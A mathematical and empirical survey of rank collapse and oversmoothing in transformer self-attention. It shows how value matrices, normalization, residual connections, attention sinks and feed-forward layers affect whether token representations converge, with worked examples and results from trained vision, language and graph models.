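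‖V_L ⋯ V_1‖ · (1 − Nε_1) ⋯ (1 − Nε_L) · D.

The theorem of Wu and colleagues for masked attention assumes that the norm of the product of value matrices stays below a constant. Under that assumption, the same ε holds for every layer and the tokens collapse.

If the value matrices make the tokens grow without limit, premise 2 can fail as well. Take two tokens at x and −x, identity query and key matrices, τ = 1 and V = 2I, which doubles every average. One layer moves x to 2x · tanh(x²). Over three layers, tokens that start at ±1 move to ±1.52, ±2.99 and ±5.98, and from then on their distance almost exactly doubles at each layer. Tokens that start at ±0.5 move to ±0.24, ±0.03 and ±0.00005. The boundary between growth and collapse is near ±0.74.

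Doubling the vectors quadruples the scores, which has the same effect on attention as dividing the temperature by four. In this example, growth isolates the tokens if it is faster than the averaging in the first few layers.

### How fast can features grow?

Suppose that tokens at layer t have length at most B_t, so that Nε_t is at least exp(−2B_t²/τ). When each value matrix is a multiple of the identity, dividing out the growth leaves a pure averaging step. The fraction of the rescaled diameter that remains after L layers is then at most the product of the factors 1 − exp(−2B_t²/τ). This product tends to zero exactly when the sum

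Σ_t exp(−2B_t²/τ)

is infinite.

In the borderline case, B_t² = (τ/2) ln t, the terms of the sum are 1/t, so the sum diverges. Multiplying the factors 1 − 1/t from layer 2 to layer L gives 1/L, so the guarantee still tends to zero, but much more slowly than exponentially. If B_t² is twice as large, the terms are 1/t² and the product is (L + 1)/(2L), which never falls below one half.

This proof therefore applies only if lengths grow very slowly with depth. At τ = 8, the borderline length is 4.3 at layer 100 and 7.4 at layer one million.

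The proof does not cover faster growth, but the tokens may still converge. With the same V = 2I and τ = 1, let the two tokens start at 1 and 2. Both give the larger token the higher score, so both move towards it. The gap between them, as a fraction of their mean, falls from 67% to 8% after one layer and 0.14% after two.

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, work out what happens to growing tokens in continuous depth. Their equation is

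dx_i/dt = Σ_j A_ij V x_j,

with the same query, key and value matrices at all times. It includes a residual connection, since each token adds the attention output to its current vector.

When V = I, the tokens typically grow like e^t. The rescaled tokens z_i = e^(−t) x_i follow Hou and Tang's averaging equation, except that the scores still use the unscaled vectors. The effective temperature therefore falls like e^(−2t), so the attention weights approach those of hardmax.

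If the combined query–key matrix is also positive definite, each rescaled token converges either to the origin or to a point on the boundary of a convex polytope determined by the starting tokens. In simulations, the tokens gathered at the polytope's corners, and there were often far fewer corners than tokens.

The outcome changes with the value matrix:

- If the eigenvalue of V with the largest absolute value is real, positive and not repeated, the rescaled tokens approach at most three parallel hyperplanes. The theorem also requires the query–key scores to be positive along the corresponding eigenvector. It fixes one coordinate of each token and leaves the others free.
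- If V = −I and the combined query–key matrix is the identity, all tokens collapse to the origin.

Geshkovski and colleagues found that some trained value matrices of ALBERT, a language model that reuses the same weights at every layer, meet the eigenvalue condition for hyperplanes. Their theorems cover a single attention head without normalization or feed-forward layers.

### Normalization

Normalization restores the bound on token lengths, so premise 2 holds whenever the query and key matrices are bounded. But it breaks premise 1, because rescaling an average to length 1 usually moves it out of the convex hull.

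Dong and colleagues conjectured that normalization plays no part in rank collapse because the value matrix could absorb its rescaling. Wu and colleagues point out that the value matrix cannot do this, because it applies the same operation to every token, whereas normalization multiplies each token by its own factor.

Their first theorem on normalization nevertheless proves that collapse can occur. The distances between tokens shrink to zero exponentially if every value matrix is orthogonal (it only rotates or reflects vectors), every token can reach every other through the mask, and the starting vectors are linearly independent.

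For full attention, a short calculation shows why, provided that no two tokens start more than 90 degrees apart. Let c be the smallest cosine between any two tokens. The dot product of two averages is a weighted average of the dot products x_k · x_l. The N pairs with k = l have dot product 1 and a total weight of at least Nε², and the rest have dot product at least c. An average of unit vectors is no longer than 1, so rescaling it cannot reduce a positive dot product. The new smallest cosine c′ therefore satisfies

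1 − c′ ≤ (1 − Nε²)(1 − c).

Orthogonal value matrices preserve lengths and angles, so they do not affect this bound.

The theorem needs some condition on the starting vectors, because two tokens at u and −u can stay there forever under full attention with V = I. Averaging pulls them towards the origin, and normalization pushes them back out.

### A value matrix that keeps two tokens apart

Wu and colleagues also construct value matrices for which normalized tokens do not collapse. Their smallest example has two tokens with two features each, and it uses a causal mask and equal attention weights. Token 1 attends only to itself, and token 2 averages both tokens. The value matrix then adds a multiple of the first feature to the second, for example sending (x, y) to (x, y + 2x).

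For token 1, each layer increases the ratio y/x by 2, so the token turns towards (0, 1) if x starts positive and (0, −1) if x starts negative. Suppose it has already reached (0, 1). Token 2 at (x, y) then has the average (x, y + 1)/2. After the value matrix and normalization, it points in the direction

(x, y + 1 + 2x).

If x = −1/2, the value matrix contributes −1 to the second feature and cancels the +1 from token 1, so the point (−1/2, −√3/2) is an equilibrium. Starting from (−1, 0), token 2 moves to (−0.707, −0.707), (−0.533, −0.846) and (−0.505, −0.863), and converges to that point. The same happens from any starting angle between 120 and 270 degrees, or about 42% of the circle. From almost every other angle, token 2 converges to token 1.

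Normalization is essential here. Without it, averaging halves the first feature of token 2 at every layer, so the repulsion fades and token 2 converges to (0, 1).

A more general theorem covers any number of tokens under a causal mask. For suitable weights, the same network has at least 2^k equilibria of rank k for every k from 1 up to the smaller of the number of tokens and the number of features. A set of inputs with positive measure does not converge to rank one. The analysis of later tokens assumes that the earlier ones have already converged.

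Tokens in these high-rank equilibria can still lie close to a single line. If the multiple in the value matrix is 10 instead of 2, each token in the full-rank equilibrium has an absolute cosine of at least 0.995 with one line. Wu and colleagues also found in simulations that only a fairly small set of starting points leads to each equilibrium.

They leave open whether similar equilibria exist under full attention. One full-rank example has two tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with identity query and key matrices and τ = 1/ln 3. Each token gives itself weight 3/4, so the averages are (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4). A value matrix with rows (3/2, −1/2) and (−1/2, 3/2) maps these averages back to (1, 0) and (0, 1).

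This equilibrium is unstable. If the tokens start 80 degrees apart, placed symmetrically about the direction (1, 1), one layer brings them to 71 degrees and they eventually merge. If they start 100 degrees apart, they move to 107 degrees and end up pointing in opposite directions. The token matrix ends up with rank one in both cases, but the tokens reach consensus only when they merge.

### Residual connections

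With a residual connection and a value matrix that multiplies every vector by a number w, the update is

x_i ← x_i + w Σ_j A_ij x_j.

The coefficients add up to 1 + w, so this is not an average unless w = 0. Uniform attention adds the same amount, w times the mean, to every token, so the difference between any two tokens stays fixed. Each layer multiplies the mean by 1 + w. The table follows two tokens that start at 3 and 1.

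| Layer | Tokens with w = 1 | Tokens with w = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| 1 | 5, 3 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 9, 7 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| 3 | 17, 15 | 1.25, −0.75 |

The tokens remain 2 apart in both columns. With w = 1, their mean grows until this gap is negligible by comparison. With w = −1/2, the mean shrinks toward zero and the tokens approach 1 and −1. In general, the relative difference shrinks to zero if w is above 0 or below −2, and grows if w is between −2 and 0.

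For positive w, the update moves each token a fraction h = w/(1 + w) of the way to its attention average, then multiplies the result by 1 + w. If the scores stay bounded however long the vectors grow, as they do with query–key normalization, the convergence argument applies to the rescaled tokens. Each layer then multiplies their diameter by at most 1 − hNε, so the residual connection slows relative collapse but does not stop it. At w = 0.1 and Δ = 2, the rescaled diameter halves within 56 layers.

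A negative w gives the other tokens negative coefficients, so each token moves away from them. The convergence argument does not apply to such a step.

A symmetric value matrix scales tokens along each of its eigenvectors by a separate number w, the eigenvalue. Under uniform attention, one positive eigenvalue is enough for relative collapse if the mean has a component along its eigenvector, because that component eventually dominates every token. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, show more generally that smoothing depends on the eigenvalues of the value and projection weights. They found that tokens grew more similar in some cases, but that this is not inevitable, even in existing pretrained models.

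Strengthening the residual connection can also keep tokens apart for a limited depth. Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues (2024), in *Lambda-Skip Connections*, multiply the old vector by a number λ before adding the attention output, then normalize. Let C be the product of their bounds on the Frobenius norms of the attention and value matrices, where the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If

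λ² > a(C + |λ|)²

and the tokens start sufficiently spread out, the squared distance from the nearest matrix with identical rows is at least a^K times its starting value after K layers.

The condition forces a below 1, so this lower bound tends to zero with depth and does not rule out eventual collapse. The requirement on the starting spread is also severe. For tokens of length 1 with 768 features, 12 layers and C = 1, the formula requires λ to exceed 50,000, which is so large that attention hardly changes the tokens.

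### Does denser attention always smooth more?

The sign of w also determines whether uniform attention makes tokens more alike than sparse attention does. Suppose that attention alone multiplies the difference between two tokens by μ and keeps their mean. Then μ = 1 if each token attends only to itself, and μ = 0 if attention is uniform. With the residual connection, one layer multiplies the relative difference by

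(1 + wμ)/(1 + w).

For w = 1/2, this factor is 1 when each token attends only to itself and 2/3 when attention is uniform. For w = −1/2, the factor is 1 and 2 respectively, so denser attention leaves the tokens less alike.

*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* extends this to general value matrices. Let d be the difference between two normalized tokens, W the value matrix combined with the output projection, and β the length of the old vectors relative to their normalized versions. As causal attention moves from self-attention alone to uniform attention, the average cosine between tokens

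- rises if β times the average of d · Wd is positive;
- falls if β times the average of d · Wd, plus the average of |Wd|², is negative.

For W = wI and β = 1, these conditions become w > 0 and −1 < w < 0. Without a residual connection, β is 0 and the second condition cannot hold. The theorem covers one layer, assumes that tokens have positive dot products on average, and approximates the average cosine by a ratio of averages. In four trained language models, about half of the heads met the first condition and few met the second. Denser attention therefore usually, but not necessarily, smooths more in practice.

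The same paper shows that a value matrix W can cancel the mixing completely for a given input. Let z_1, …, z_N be linearly independent normalized tokens under uniform causal attention, and let W satisfy Wz_1 = z_1 and Wz_i = z_i − z_(i−1) for every later token. When token i averages the first i of these vectors, all terms cancel except z_i/i. Attention then adds to each token only a multiple of itself, so every token keeps its direction at any depth. However, this W is tailored to one input, and a practical network would need one W that works for many. According to the paper, training would probably not find such a matrix.

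Sparse attention can instead keep tokens apart by not transferring information. In the pure averaging model, an attention sink speeds up collapse because every token moves towards it. With a residual connection, the sink slows collapse if the value matrix sends its vector to zero, because weight on the sink then adds nothing. For example, with w = 0.1 and uniform attention, the relative difference halves in about 7 layers. If such a sink takes 99% of the attention and the other tokens share the rest equally, all the weights are still positive, but halving takes about 693 layers.

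A head can also avoid mixing through diagonal attention, in which each token attends only to itself. This still adds an update, Wx_i, to the token, whereas the sink leaves it unchanged. A sink may be the only way for a head to output exactly zero, because if the value vectors of all the other tokens lie strictly on one side of a plane through the origin, no weighted average of them can be zero.

Sinks may also be easier to learn than diagonal attention. Training often penalizes large weights, and for query and key matrices this penalty corresponds to the sum of the singular values of their combined matrix. If N tokens are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and the selected score leads the others by g, this sum is g√N for a sink and gN for diagonal attention. For 1,000 tokens, these are about 32g and 1,000g. The comparison can change when the update from diagonal attention is useful, since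 a network with a sink must produce that update elsewhere.

### Feed-forward layers and several heads

A feed-forward layer applies the same function to every token. If it stretches the distance between any two vectors by at most a factor K, its Lipschitz constant, it can undo some of the averaging. Combining K with the earlier bound for identity query and key matrices gives

D′ ≤ K · D · tanh(D²/(4τ)) ≤ K · D³/(4τ)

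for the largest distance between tokens after attention and one feed-forward layer, without a residual connection. Tokens closer than 2√(τ/K) still collapse, however many layers follow. A steeper function lowers this threshold but cannot remove it. Dong and colleagues' bound for general query and key matrices contains the Lipschitz constant in a similar way, which, as Arangath Joseph and colleagues note, allows a wider range of weights before the bound forces collapse.

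Above the threshold, a feed-forward layer can keep tokens apart indefinitely. For example, if two tokens start at 1 and −1 and τ = 10, attention moves them to about 0.1 and −0.1. The feed-forward layer can restore the original values by multiplying its input by 20 and limiting the result to between −1 and 1. Two ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero, can compute this as ReLU(20x + 1) − ReLU(20x − 1) − 1.

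Symmetric pairs that start beyond about ±0.71 eventually reach ±1, while closer pairs collapse. The pair starts about 1.415 apart at this boundary, just above the general threshold of 2√(10/20) ≈ 1.414, which comes from the looser cubic bound.

Several heads can also move tokens out of the convex hull, because a layer adds the heads' outputs, and their value matrices may have opposite signs. If one head attends only to the current token and doubles it, while another averages all tokens equally and reverses the sign, tokens at 1 and 3 move to 0 and 4, which doubles the gap between them.

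The layer multiplies the largest distance between tokens by at most the sum of ‖V_h‖κ(A_h) over the heads h, where V_h and A_h are each head's value and attention matrices. When scores depend only on the token vectors, similar tokens produce nearly uniform attention rows in every head, so every κ(A_h) is close to zero. Using several heads therefore cannot stop tokens that are already similar enough from collapsing.

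But if scores depend on position, a head can select the current token even when all the vectors are similar, so the doubling in the example can enlarge very small differences.

If all tokens are exactly equal, attention keeps them equal whatever their positions or the mask, because averaging identical vectors returns the same vector. Value matrices, normalization, residual connections and feed-forward layers also keep them equal, because they treat every token identically. Only an input that differs between positions, such as a position vector added to each token, can make the tokens different again.

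If only some tokens are equal, whether they stay equal depends on the mask and the position scores. Under full attention without position information, two equal tokens have the same query and therefore the same attention weights, so they stay equal. Under a causal mask, the later token averages over more tokens than the earlier one, so the two can become different.

### Networks before training

The weights are random at initialization, so the average effect of a residual layer can be calculated. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the attention output by a strength α before adding it to the layer's input vector. The calculation assumes that the feed-forward layers are linear and that attention is uniform. The second assumption becomes exact as the number of entries in each query grows.

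Each layer then adds the same random vector to every token, as in the two-token residual example. This leaves the differences between tokens unchanged and multiplies the expected squared length of the tokens' mean by 1 + α². The linear feed-forward layers multiply the squared differences and the squared length of the mean by the same factor on average, so they do not affect the correlation between tokens.

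For two perpendicular tokens of equal length, the correlation after L layers is

((1 + α²)^L − 1) / ((1 + α²)^L + 1).

If α is a nonzero constant, the correlation tends to 1 with depth, so residual connections alone do not prevent relative collapse. If α = 1/√L, the correlation approaches (e − 1)/(e + 1), about 0.46. Noci and colleagues prove both limits for any number of tokens of equal length, though the second limit depends on the input.

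The third column of the table gives an approximate calculation for attention alone, with normalization just before it. The vectors carried over from earlier layers grow, but each normalized update does not, so later layers have less effect.

| Layers L | α = 1, no normalization | α = 1, normalization before attention | α = 1/√L, no normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
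| 12 | 0.9995 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 48 | 1 − 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.98 | 0.46 |

This agrees with simulations by Noci and colleagues, in which normalization before attention slowed the rise in correlation when α was constant but made little difference when α was scaled by depth.

In untrained attention-only networks based on BERT, normalization had a stronger effect. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens collapsed without it, but adding normalization alone kept the distance between them well above zero, even after 128 layers. Neither of their theorems on normalization covers random value matrices, so this result is only empirical.

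Collapse at initialization also makes training harder. If all tokens are identical, changing the attention weights does not change the weighted average of the tokens, so the gradients for the query and key matrices are zero. For tokens with correlation ρ, Noci and colleagues calculate that the expected squared gradient for the query matrix is proportional to (1 − ρ)². At the six-layer correlation in the first column, the expected squared gradient is about a thousandth of what it is for uncorrelated tokens.

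In tests of the remedy on German-to-English translation with plain gradient descent, a network with normalization scored 31.4 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Replacing normalization with residual scaling raised BLEU to 32.8, and rescaling the attention scores as well raised it to 35.7. The standard network, with normalization and the adaptive optimizer Adam, scored 35.4.

A model can avoid uniform attention and still fail to train. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025), by Giorlandino and Goldt, distinguishes rank collapse from entropy collapse, in which each token concentrates its attention on a few others at random. For a 60-layer BERT model, the paper maps which settings lead to each failure and which allow training. Models that start in either failing region do not train. Strong enough residual connections prevent rank collapse. *Homogenized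 Transformers* (2026) describes a related way to choose the initial weights, called the "edge of chaos", which puts both the forward signal and the gradients at the boundary between two regimes.

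## What do measurements on trained networks show?

Some studies of trained transformers multiply the attention matrices of successive layers and measure how close the product is to rank one, while others compare the token vectors directly. In the pure averaging model, the product determines the tokens, so both measurements would show the same collapse. In a trained network, value matrices, normalization and feed-forward layers also change the tokens, so the two measurements can give different results.

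### Attention rollout

Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced attention rollout in 2020 to summarize how attention passes information through a network. Rollout averages the heads of each layer into one attention matrix A, replaces A with ½(I + A), and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. The identity I represents the residual connection, which carries each token to the next layer unchanged. The product is row-stochastic, so the Dobrushin coefficient κ, half the largest L1 distance between two rows, measures how far the product is from giving every token the same average.

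Biccari and colleagues bound the coefficient of each factor by

κ(½(I + A)) ≤ ½(1 + κ(A)).

Two rows of ½(I + A) differ by half the difference between the same rows of A plus half the difference between those rows of I. Half the L1 distance between any two different rows of I is 1, so the bound follows from the triangle inequality. The product of the bounds over all layers is an upper bound on κ for the whole rollout.

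Biccari and colleagues also prove that each factor has κ of at least (N − 2)/(2(N − 1)), which is close to ½ when there are many tokens. A bound that multiplies single-layer coefficients can therefore guarantee little more than a halving per layer, however evenly the tokens attend.

### Rollout in networks that predict age

Biccari and colleagues measured rollout in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. They trained networks with 3 to 20 layers, with three random seeds per depth, and averaged each network's rollout over its test data. The table compares κ for some of these networks with 2^(−L), the value κ would have if all rows of A were identical at every layer. R² is the share of the variation in age that the network explains.

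| Layers L | κ of the averaged rollout | 2^(−L) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.694 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 | 0.687 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 0.692 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 | 0.686 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 0.689 |

The measured κ stays within a factor of two of 2^(−L), so by this measure attention in these networks mixes almost as strongly as attention with identical rows. But how fast κ falls depends heavily on the weight of ½ that rollout gives the residual connection. With a weight of 0.9, κ would still be 0.12 after 20 layers, even with identical rows.

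Accuracy barely changed while κ fell by five orders of magnitude. The stable accuracy does not show that the tokens stayed distinct, because the network averages its final token vectors before predicting the age, and identical tokens could produce the same prediction.

Biccari and colleagues also compared trained networks with randomly initialized ones, but only by the mean row of the rollout. The total absolute difference between this row and uniform weights was 0.13 to 0.16 in the trained networks and 0.018 in the random ones, so the trained networks gave some measurements more weight than others. They did not report κ for the random networks, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether training strengthens the contraction. Their real data came from a single biomedical cohort. Rollout also contracted with depth on a second dataset, which ChatGPT generated and which Biccari and colleagues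 treat only as an illustration.

### When the layer bound is exact

In the first layer of the three-token example, κ(A) is 1/5, and κ(½(I + A)) equals the bound of 0.6. If A instead swaps two tokens, κ(A) and the bound are both 1, but κ(½(I + A)) is 0 because both rows of ½(I + A) are (½, ½).

Rola proves that the bound is exact if and only if some pair of tokens i and k attains κ(A) and satisfies

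A_ii ≥ A_ki and A_kk ≥ A_ik.

The condition is that each token of the pair must attend to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. The residual connection adds weight to each token's own position. If the condition holds, this added weight increases the existing difference between the two rows. Otherwise it cancels part of that difference, as in the swap.

Rola tested the condition on eight pretrained networks, with 512 inputs each. DINOv2 is a family of image models trained without labels, while DeiT-B and ViT-B/16 were trained on labelled images. RoBERTa and DistilBERT are language models whose tokens attend in both directions, and their inputs were passages of 128 tokens. Rola also trained FT-Transformer, a model for tabular data, on house prices (California Housing) and particle collisions (Higgs). The tests used 4,000 rows of each dataset and three seeds.

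The table gives the share of input–layer pairs for which the bound is exact. The first column of results leaves out special tokens, which represent no particular patch, word or feature. These include registers, extra tokens that some DINOv2 models use to hold information about the whole image.

| Network | Without special tokens | With all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 100% | 91.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 99.9% | 83.8% |
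| DINOv2-L | 99.98% | 81.9% |
| DINOv2-B, no registers | 99.95% | 97.4% |
| DeiT-B | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.4% | 64.1% |
| RoBERTa | 99.7% | 89.7% |
| DistilBERT | 100% | 96.8% |
| FT-Transformer, California Housing, 3 blocks | 18.7% | 16.1% |
| FT-Transformer, California Housing, 6 blocks | 11.3% | 9.8% |
| FT-Transformer, Higgs, 3 blocks | 44.4% | 32.3% |

Random row-stochastic matrices meet the condition only 24–30% of the time. Adding a common sink and extra self-attention to some of them raises this to 58–63%. The near-perfect results for DINOv2 and the language models therefore reflect a real regularity in their trained attention. Rola does not know what causes it, or why the models trained on labelled images fail to meet the condition in their later layers.

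Most failures in DeiT-B and ViT-B/16 are small. At the median failure, the bound overstates attention's contribution to the coefficient by 1.6% and 3.7%, respectively. For FT-Transformer, the median overstatement is 5% on Higgs and 23–38% on California Housing, where there are few tokens and individual weights are large.

The product of the layer bounds can be loose for the whole stack even when each bound is exact for its own layer. Without special tokens, this product averages 0.44, 0.36 and 0.065 for DINOv2-S, -B and -L, but the averaged rollouts have κ of only 0.093, 0.075 and 0.0022. One reason is that successive layers mix better together than their separate coefficients indicate. Averaging over images also lowers κ by evening out differences between individual attention patterns.

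The bound from the smallest weight, κ ≤ 1 − Nε, is looser still. Rola computed it for DINOv2's patch attention after averaging over heads and images. This averaging favours the bound because it fills in weights near zero, yet the bound still exceeded the true κ at every layer, by factors of 1.06 to 4.5. The average excess was 24–41% per layer, depending on the model, and even 24% would compound to a factor of about 13 over 12 layers. The bound is enough to prove consensus at unlimited depth, but it greatly underestimates how much these networks mix tokens at their actual depth.

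κ compares only the two most different rows, so a single unusual token can determine it. At about half of the layers in each DINOv2 model, excluding one register or classification token from the comparison lowered κ, by up to 0.16. At the other layers, excluding any one token changed κ by at most a few thousandths. A high κ can therefore come from one special token even when the image patches mix well.

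### A collapsed rollout with distinct tokens

For the 24-layer DINOv2-L, a rollout with κ = 0.0022 would leave at most 0.22% of each feature's original diameter. This coefficient describes an average over 512 images, and a single image's rollout may have a larger coefficient. But the product of the layer bounds limits the average single-image coefficient to 0.065, so rollout predicts a strong collapse for typical images too.

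The patch vectors do not collapse in this way. The DINOv2 paper had already shown that they support semantic segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, and depth estimation from a single image. Neither would be possible if all patches had the same vector.

Rola's result therefore shows that a nearly rank-one rollout does not imply interchangeable tokens. It does not refute the consensus theorem, because a full DINOv2 layer does not replace tokens with weighted averages. It also does not show that the patches stay equally distinct at every depth, because Rola did not measure their similarity and a segmentation program can amplify small but consistent differences between them.

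The experiment also does not show what keeps the patches distinct. Rollout leaves out the value matrices, normalization and feed-forward layers, and it gives the residual connection a weight of ½, whereas DINOv2 scales the output of each attention and feed-forward step by learned factors.

Rola did not test decoder-only models, the text-generating language models that use a causal mask. Under this mask the first token attends only to itself, so its row overlaps with the row of token j only in the weight A_j1. This makes κ at least 1 minus the smallest such weight. The first column is also common to all rows, which gives the same number as an upper bound. For one causal attention matrix, therefore,

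κ(A) = 1 − min over j of A_j1.

The coefficient depends only on the smallest attention weight from any token to the first one, so it doesn't otherwise measure how the later tokens mix.

Lee gives an example from one head of LLaMA-3.2-1B, where the first token's score averages about 6.1 above the row mean. In a row of 256 tokens where the gap is exactly 6.1, the first token gets at most 64% of the weight, so κ for the head would be at least 0.36.

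### Token similarity in language models

*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* reports that the cosine between token vectors is typically positive across the layers of trained language models. It also separates the effect of the value matrices from that of mixing in LLaMA3-8B, using 50 text sequences.

When each token received only its own vector, transformed by a head's value and output matrices, the average cosine between tokens fell. Using the trained attention weights to mix these updates across tokens raised it to slightly above its starting level. Uniform weights raised it much further. The calculation enlarges each head's update to match the size of the token vectors, because a real layer adds up many heads. It therefore shows the direction of each effect better than its size in a real layer.

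The net effect over many layers is less clear. *ShiftRAG* (2026) examined Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B. The covariance between different tokens' vectors generally rose with depth, most clearly in the late layers. Effective rank, a continuous estimate of how many directions the vectors span, fell or stayed low. Language models further trained for both text generation and document retrieval generally showed higher covariance and lower effective rank in deep layers.

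Vector length can distort both measures. Covariance can rise simply because vectors get longer, and a single very long vector can lower effective rank. Suppose 100 token vectors are all perpendicular to each other, 99 of them with length 1 and one with length 100. The long vector accounts for 99% of the total squared length. The entropy of the squared singular values, a common basis for effective rank, is therefore only about 2% of its maximum, although no two vectors point in similar directions.

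*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tracked this kind of entropy in six trained models working on mathematics problems. The entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and recovered in later ones. The drop came at the same depth where the vector of the first token, which marks the beginning of the sequence, became extremely long and began to attract much of the attention. The paper identifies the long vector as the main cause of the drop. Low rank in the middle of a language model is therefore weak evidence that ordinary tokens have become alike.

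In the pure averaging model with a causal mask, the first token stays fixed and all the others approach it. *OrthoRank* (2025) found partly similar behavior in five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Once the first token had become an attention sink, its vector changed little in direction from layer to layer, and the cosine similarity between it and other tokens rose with depth. Similarity to an ordinary token at position 50 showed no consistent trend.

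The cosine similarity between the first token and a later one can rise without the two aligning, because it may only rise from a negative value towards zero, where the vectors are perpendicular. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns* found no positive cosine between the first token and any of the 256 tokens after it, measured at the input to attention in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B. For tokens to reach consensus on a nonzero vector, their cosine would have to be 1.

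*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) compared every pair of tokens at each layer of GPT-2 Medium and found a group of tokens whose cosine similarity to one another was 1, while other tokens pointed in different directions. The paper calls this partial rank collapse. The group resembles the long-lived groups in theoretical models of attention, but the measurement does not show whether averaging produced it or whether the other tokens would eventually join it.

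### Image and graph models

The same paper found groups of aligned tokens in trained vision transformers. Together with DINOv2's success at segmentation, this suggests that some image patches can become aligned without the whole image collapsing to one vector. The paper's modified attention, based on a Hopfield network, a type of memory network, strongly suppressed these groups in both GPT-2 and the vision models.

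*Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (Liu, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to let attention heads add less to their nodes. An ordinary head must give a total weight of one to the available nodes, even if none of them is useful. The paper's network multiplies each feature of each head's output by a gate, a computed number between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 almost removes that feature's update. The attention weights still sum to one, but the gated output can leave the convex hull of the value vectors.

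The table shows the mean distance between node vectors, an indicator of their diversity, for networks trained with and without the gate on ZINC, a dataset of molecules. It also shows the average prediction error.

| Layers | Diversity, no gate | Diversity, gate | Error, no gate | Error, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.092 | 0.079 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.075 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.070 | 0.059 |
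| 12 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.078 | 0.061 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.095 | 0.068 |

The 16-layer gated network had 73% of the diversity of the 4-layer gated network, while the 16-layer ordinary network had 51% of the diversity of its 4-layer counterpart. Liu and colleagues trained a separate network for each depth, so these figures do not follow the same nodes from layer to layer, and they combine the effect of depth with differences in training. The networks also pass messages along the edges of each molecule, which can make nodes more alike even without attention.

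The gate improved accuracy at every depth, and its extra parameters explain little of the improvement. When Liu and colleagues added the same number of parameters to the feed-forward layers of an ungated network, its error fell from 0.070 to 0.068. The gated network's error was 0.059.

The nodes stayed more diverse with the gate than without it, even though the gated network spread its attention more evenly. At layer 10, the entropy of the attention weights was 2.61 with the gate and 1.72 without it. In pure averaging, more even weights usually bring tokens together faster, so the weights alone would have given the wrong ranking. The gate probably kept the nodes diverse by reducing how much of each average reached them.

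Predictions sometimes improved as diversity fell. When the ordinary network grew from 4 to 10 layers, its diversity fell by about a third and its error by about a quarter. Smoothing can remove noise as well as useful differences. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) likewise argues that collapse can be good or bad, since some arrangements of similar tokens make a task easier.

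Learned attention can also concentrate node vectors in fewer dimensions. Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, compared a graph attention network with a network of the same depth and width that averages neighbours with fixed weights. On three small graphs of web pages, four dimensions captured 9 to 28 percentage points more of the variation in node vectors with learned attention than with fixed weights. Neighbour averaging alone cannot explain that difference. The measure does not show whether the vectors converge to a common value or remain far apart within a few dimensions.

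### Do attention sinks limit mixing?

Trained language models often concentrate their attention on very few tokens. In nine GPT-2 and Pythia models, Balasubramanian found that the largest share of attention going to a single token exceeded 20% on average within the first quarter of the layers. It later peaked at 57% to 78%, depending on the model.

Barbero and colleagues propose that a sink at the first token helps a model avoid excessive mixing. A shared sink speeds up collapse in the pure averaging model, so the proposal depends on the sink's value vector being close to zero, which makes attention to the sink add almost nothing.

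Rollout cannot detect this. Suppose each token after the first gives 60% of its weight to the first token and 40% to itself, and the first token's value vector is zero. Then κ(A) is 0.4 and ½(I + A) has κ = 0.7, so after 24 layers rollout attributes 99.98% of every token's vector to the first token. But no information has moved between tokens, because each head adds only a transformed copy of the token's own vector.

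Several measurements support the proposal. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that the value vector of the marker at the start of the text is disproportionately short. They also found that token vectors were considerably more spread out around their mean when the prompt included this marker than when it didn't. The LLaMA3-8B experiment with uniform attention also supports the proposal, since spreading the weights over all earlier tokens made token vectors much more alike.

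Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of the sink. Removing the marker makes the input differ from what the model was trained on, so other parts of its computation may change too. Distance from the mean also depends on vector length, so an extremely long vector at the first token can raise it. Uniform attention is an extreme replacement, because a head without a sink could still attend to only a few relevant tokens.

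A sink with a short value vector can also still affect the output. Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, while the other value vectors have length 1. The sink then contributes a vector of length 0.09, and all other tokens together contribute one of length at most 0.10. The sink's contribution has the same direction at every token, so it can make the token representations slightly more alike.

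*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) gives evidence that short sink vectors can matter. In the models it studies, which process several kinds of input such as text, images and sound, the sinks had short keys and values, but both had a consistent structure. Setting the most important component of the sink's key to zero substantially reduced attention to the sink. The paper proposes that sink values similarly carry a signal to many tokens, in which case the sink would do more than switch attention heads off.

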